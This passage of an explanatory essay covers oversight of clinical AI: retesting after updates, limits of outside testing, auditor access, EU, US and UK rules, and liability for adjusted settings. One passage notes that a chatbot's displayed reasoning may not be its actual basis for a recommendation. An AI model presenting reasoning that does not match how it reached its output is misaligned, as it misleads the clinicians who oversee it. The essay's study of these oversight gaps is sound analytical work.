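The result applies only to the version the hospital tested. An update may improve average performance but stop one lever from working for one kind of patient, so the hospital has to repeat the sweep after each update. If it reuses the same stored cases, any difference between the old and new results must come from the software. The hospital also has to retest after its own changes, such as a new scanner or new laboratory units, and this requires fresh cases because the stored ones don't reflect those changes.

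Some updates may arrive without anyone at the hospital noticing, particularly if the model runs on the maker's computers. A hospital could rerun 50 fixed cases every night and compare the outputs. If an update changes 5 per cent of results, the first night's run has a 92 per cent chance of catching it. If an update changes only 1 per cent, the chance is 39 per cent, and rerunning the same 50 cases on later nights won't improve it. The maker could also publish a fingerprint of each version, which is a short code computed from the model's weights. The code changes if the weights change, but reveals nothing about them.

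Regulators don't necessarily review each new version. In the United States, a maker can ask the FDA to authorise a plan that specifies future changes and how the maker will test them. Changes that follow the plan need no new application. This lets improvements reach patients sooner, but the maker's tests won't include the hospital's combination of settings.

### What no outside test can promise

For any set of test cases, another model could give the same answers on all of them and a different answer for the next patient. Testing every possible input is impossible, because even a small greyscale image, 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades, can take about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ forms.

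Hospitals therefore cannot rule out hidden shortcuts by testing a model from outside. Suppose a model has learned that images from portable X-ray machines usually show pneumonia, because staff use those machines for patients too ill to move. The shortcut works on the hospital's past cases, so the test results look good, but it stops working when the hospital starts to use portable machines for everyone. Testers who suspect this shortcut can check for it by comparing the model's results on images from portable and fixed machines, but they cannot check for shortcuts they haven't thought of.

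An interface also can't guarantee that its explanations are faithful. A clinician can edit a displayed step or cover part of an image, and this may show that an explanation doesn't fit the system's behaviour. But two programs can use different calculations and still give the same output for every input, so behaviour alone can't show which calculation the system used.

Third, nobody can promise safety in untested conditions, such as a new disease or a sensor that fails in an unfamiliar way. A hard limit will still hold in those conditions, which is the main reason to have one, but it may not keep the patient safe.

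### Deeper access for auditors

One response to these gaps in outside access is to give independent auditors the code, weights and training records. An auditor who can read the code could quickly confirm that a dose cap is separate from the model, or that a second network doesn't receive the original scan. With the weights, the auditor could calculate which small change to an image would flip the result, rather than guessing. With the training records, the auditor could check for missing patient groups.

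In *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, grants that intellectual property deserves some protection but holds that the need for explainable medical AI comes first. AMA policy also calls for third parties, rather than developers, to judge whether a tool is explainable enough, according to Hearing Review. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School told reporters that injured patients may struggle to get information about a product's inner workings, and to prove that the AI caused the harm or that a reasonable alternative design existed, according to Medical Brief.

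Makers reply with the same concerns about copying and theft that lead them to keep the weights secret. They also object to the cost. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of a pathology software company. Under the EU's device rules, the company already has to show that its product is clinically valid and monitor it after sale, and the trade association says a separate procedure for the AI part would add no meaningful safety check.

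The arguments about copying and theft are good reasons not to publish the weights, but much weaker reasons to refuse an auditor who works on the maker's premises and computers under a duty of confidentiality. The argument about cost is harder to dismiss, because experts can't work out a large model's reasons from its weights, so even an audit with full access would find some shortcuts and miss others. Access is most clearly worth the expense for claims about structure, which an auditor can check directly and a hospital can't.

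The EU's AI Act lets the bodies that certify products ask for access to a trained model, including its weights, if they need it to judge whether the product complies and have exhausted other reasonable means. Market surveillance authorities can obtain source code under similar conditions, but the Act gives hospitals neither right.

### The European Union: detailed duties, not yet in force for devices

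Two articles of the AI Act are directly relevant to control interfaces. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The maker's instructions must state the system's purpose and accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the measures for human oversight.

Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Other articles require automatic logs and oblige deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

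Neither article requires a maker to disclose weights to hospitals or to offer sliders or concept corrections. A product with clear instructions, an override and a stop button could probably comply while leaving clinicians little to adjust. Article 14 also lists what people must be able to do, but the experiments with planted errors show that physicians who are free to reject bad advice still accept some of it.

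These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 13 and 14. The postponements happened mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready.

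The exemption for older products may matter more than the deadline. According to Cooley, a maker that lawfully sold a model before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, but a significantly redesigned version must meet them all. Makers therefore have a reason to delay major redesigns, including ones that would give clinicians better controls. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, which may apply to some products in public hospitals.

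Legislators also debated whether the Act should apply directly to medical devices. In March 2026, members of the European Parliament considered moving devices to Section B of the Act's first annex. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that medical AI would keep its "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful duties attached to it. MedTech Europe answered that the move would not reduce oversight, since the same checks would take place under the device rules. The final text moved machinery to Section B but not medical devices, as Morgan Lewis (2026) notes with regret.

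A Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Parliament's health committee has adopted its own position on reforming those rules, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. If the device rules do become the primary framework, clinicians' protection will depend on how much of Articles 13 and 14 legislators copy into them.

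### The United States: can the clinician review the basis?

In American law, whether the FDA regulates clinical software as a device depends partly on whether clinicians can check its recommendations. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is exempt from device regulation if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about a patient or general medical knowledge such as guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

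For the last condition, the FDA's guidance recommends a plain-language account of the software's purpose, its required inputs, how the algorithm works, and the data and studies behind it. The output should also flag relevant details about the patient, such as missing values. The clinician needs time to use this information, so software for urgent decisions is unlikely to qualify.

The prostate software and the lung programs fail the first condition because they analyse images, so they remain devices however well their makers explain them. A program that recommends a drug from the patient's records could pass.

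The test concerns what the maker intends clinicians to be able to do, not whether they do it. It also fits language models badly. A chatbot can print guidelines, patient data and a chain of reasoning beside its recommendation for a doctor to review. But if the recommendation didn't depend on that reasoning, the doctor has reviewed an argument for it rather than the system's actual basis for making it. The doctor may still be able to decide well, provided the facts are right and nothing important is missing.

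The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). AdvaMed, the US device makers' association, wants the agency to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's actual risk. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold makers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the groups say makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

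Hospitals would still need to test products under either arrangement, because makers can see more of their own models but can't see how a product behaves with a particular hospital's scanners, patients and thresholds.

### The United Kingdom: a simulation and a commission

British regulators have so far explored these questions more than they have ruled on them. In March 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop where regulators, clinicians, academics and companies considered what different people need from an explanation. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* presents the results as findings, not formal policy.

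Participants agreed that explanations should differ by audience. Regulators need to know how a model behaves across all its predictions, while clinicians need to know why it produced this result for this patient. Too much information can reduce confidence and too little can lead to blind trust, so they favoured a summary that users can expand for more detail.

The MHRA's earlier work identified three problems with explanation methods. Many add a layer of interpretation without showing how the model itself works, which can make mistakes more likely. Many explanations are unclear or too thin to be useful. The third problem is the belief that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable, which the MHRA calls a myth. The MHRA's claim is too strong as a general rule. Whether interpretability reduces accuracy depends on the task, since concept models matched an ordinary network on knee X-rays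 but did worse on birds.

The participants also doubted that a human in the loop is enough protection. They noted that clinicians may start to question their own judgement when they override a system, and asked how, in practice, anyone would detect a flaw in its logic. Some were wary of using a second AI as a check. If the two disagree, somebody has to work out which is right, and both may be wrong.

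The test case was OncoFlow, which suggests cancer treatments. One model extracts facts from the patient's records, and a second matches them to treatments using sources such as national guidelines and clinical trials. Participants wanted the displayed reasoning to make any gaps in the sources obvious. They also pointed out that a system reading only the record will miss what a doctor learns by talking to patients, such as their preferences and home circumstances. A view of the intermediate steps would reveal that omission only if the designers had listed what the system doesn't consider.

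A larger inquiry, the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), reported on 10 September. Its recommendations for a future framework cover regulation over a product's whole life, responsibility across the health system, and trust and transparency. Its two chairs, both doctors, write that patients and the public consistently stressed human oversight and wanted accountability to remain clear. The recommendations do not bind makers or hospitals, so existing device law applies until the government acts on them.

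### Who answers for a setting someone changed?

On 29 October 2026, the AMA published a framework on liability for clinical AI. It divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Such a clause makes one party cover the other's losses, so a hospital that signs one may have to pay for the vendor's mistake. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't be the last barrier between AI and patient harm when so much of AI's development and deployment is beyond their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

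Two weeks later, the AMA went further and called for laws to shield physicians from liability when a product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants organisations that require the use of a particular product to be held responsible for the harm its errors cause. An older set of AMA principles, described by Nashville Medical News, already placed liability on whoever is best able to know and reduce the risks, and on anyone who makes a tool compulsory.

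The AMA represents physicians and naturally wants them to carry less of the risk, but it has a point about contracts. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The maker of a control interface could similarly argue that a doctor who had a slider and an override controlled the result. That argument would be fair only if the doctor could have used those controls to prevent the harm.

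Responsibility for settings is hard to allocate because all three parties influence them. Suppose a doctor on a night shift raises a sepsis alert threshold from 25 to 40 to reduce false alarms. A patient whose score peaks at 32 gets no alert and dies.

If the maker tested a threshold of 40 and stated how many cases that setting would miss, it has kept its promise, and the question is whether choosing 40 was reasonable. If the maker let the slider go up to 40 without testing it there, the maker shares the blame. The hospital should answer for letting one doctor change an alert that a whole ward relied on, especially if colleagues couldn't see the new threshold. The doctor should answer for ignoring a clear warning or a department rule, but not for consequences that nobody had explained.

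Now suppose nobody changed the setting, but an update rescaled the scores so that a threshold of 25 catches fewer patients than before. The doctor has done nothing wrong. The maker should have announced the change, and the hospital should have repeated its tests.

The AMA's proposed shield depends on what "as intended" means for an adjustable product. The simplest reading is that any value within the maker's tested range counts as intended use, which would give a slider's limits legal weight. But the shield shouldn't protect a doctor who chooses a reckless value within that range, or doctors would have less reason to choose carefully.

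Similarly, under the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the maker's legal duties. The Act defines a substantial modification partly as a change that the maker did not foresee in its original assessment. Choosing a value from a tested range therefore shouldn't count, but retraining the model on the hospital's own corrections might.

These distinctions will help in court only if someone can establish what the setting was. The log should record who changed it, when, the old and new values, and which version was running. The AI Act will require deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Patients often bring claims years after an injury, so a hospital would be wise to keep the logs much longer.
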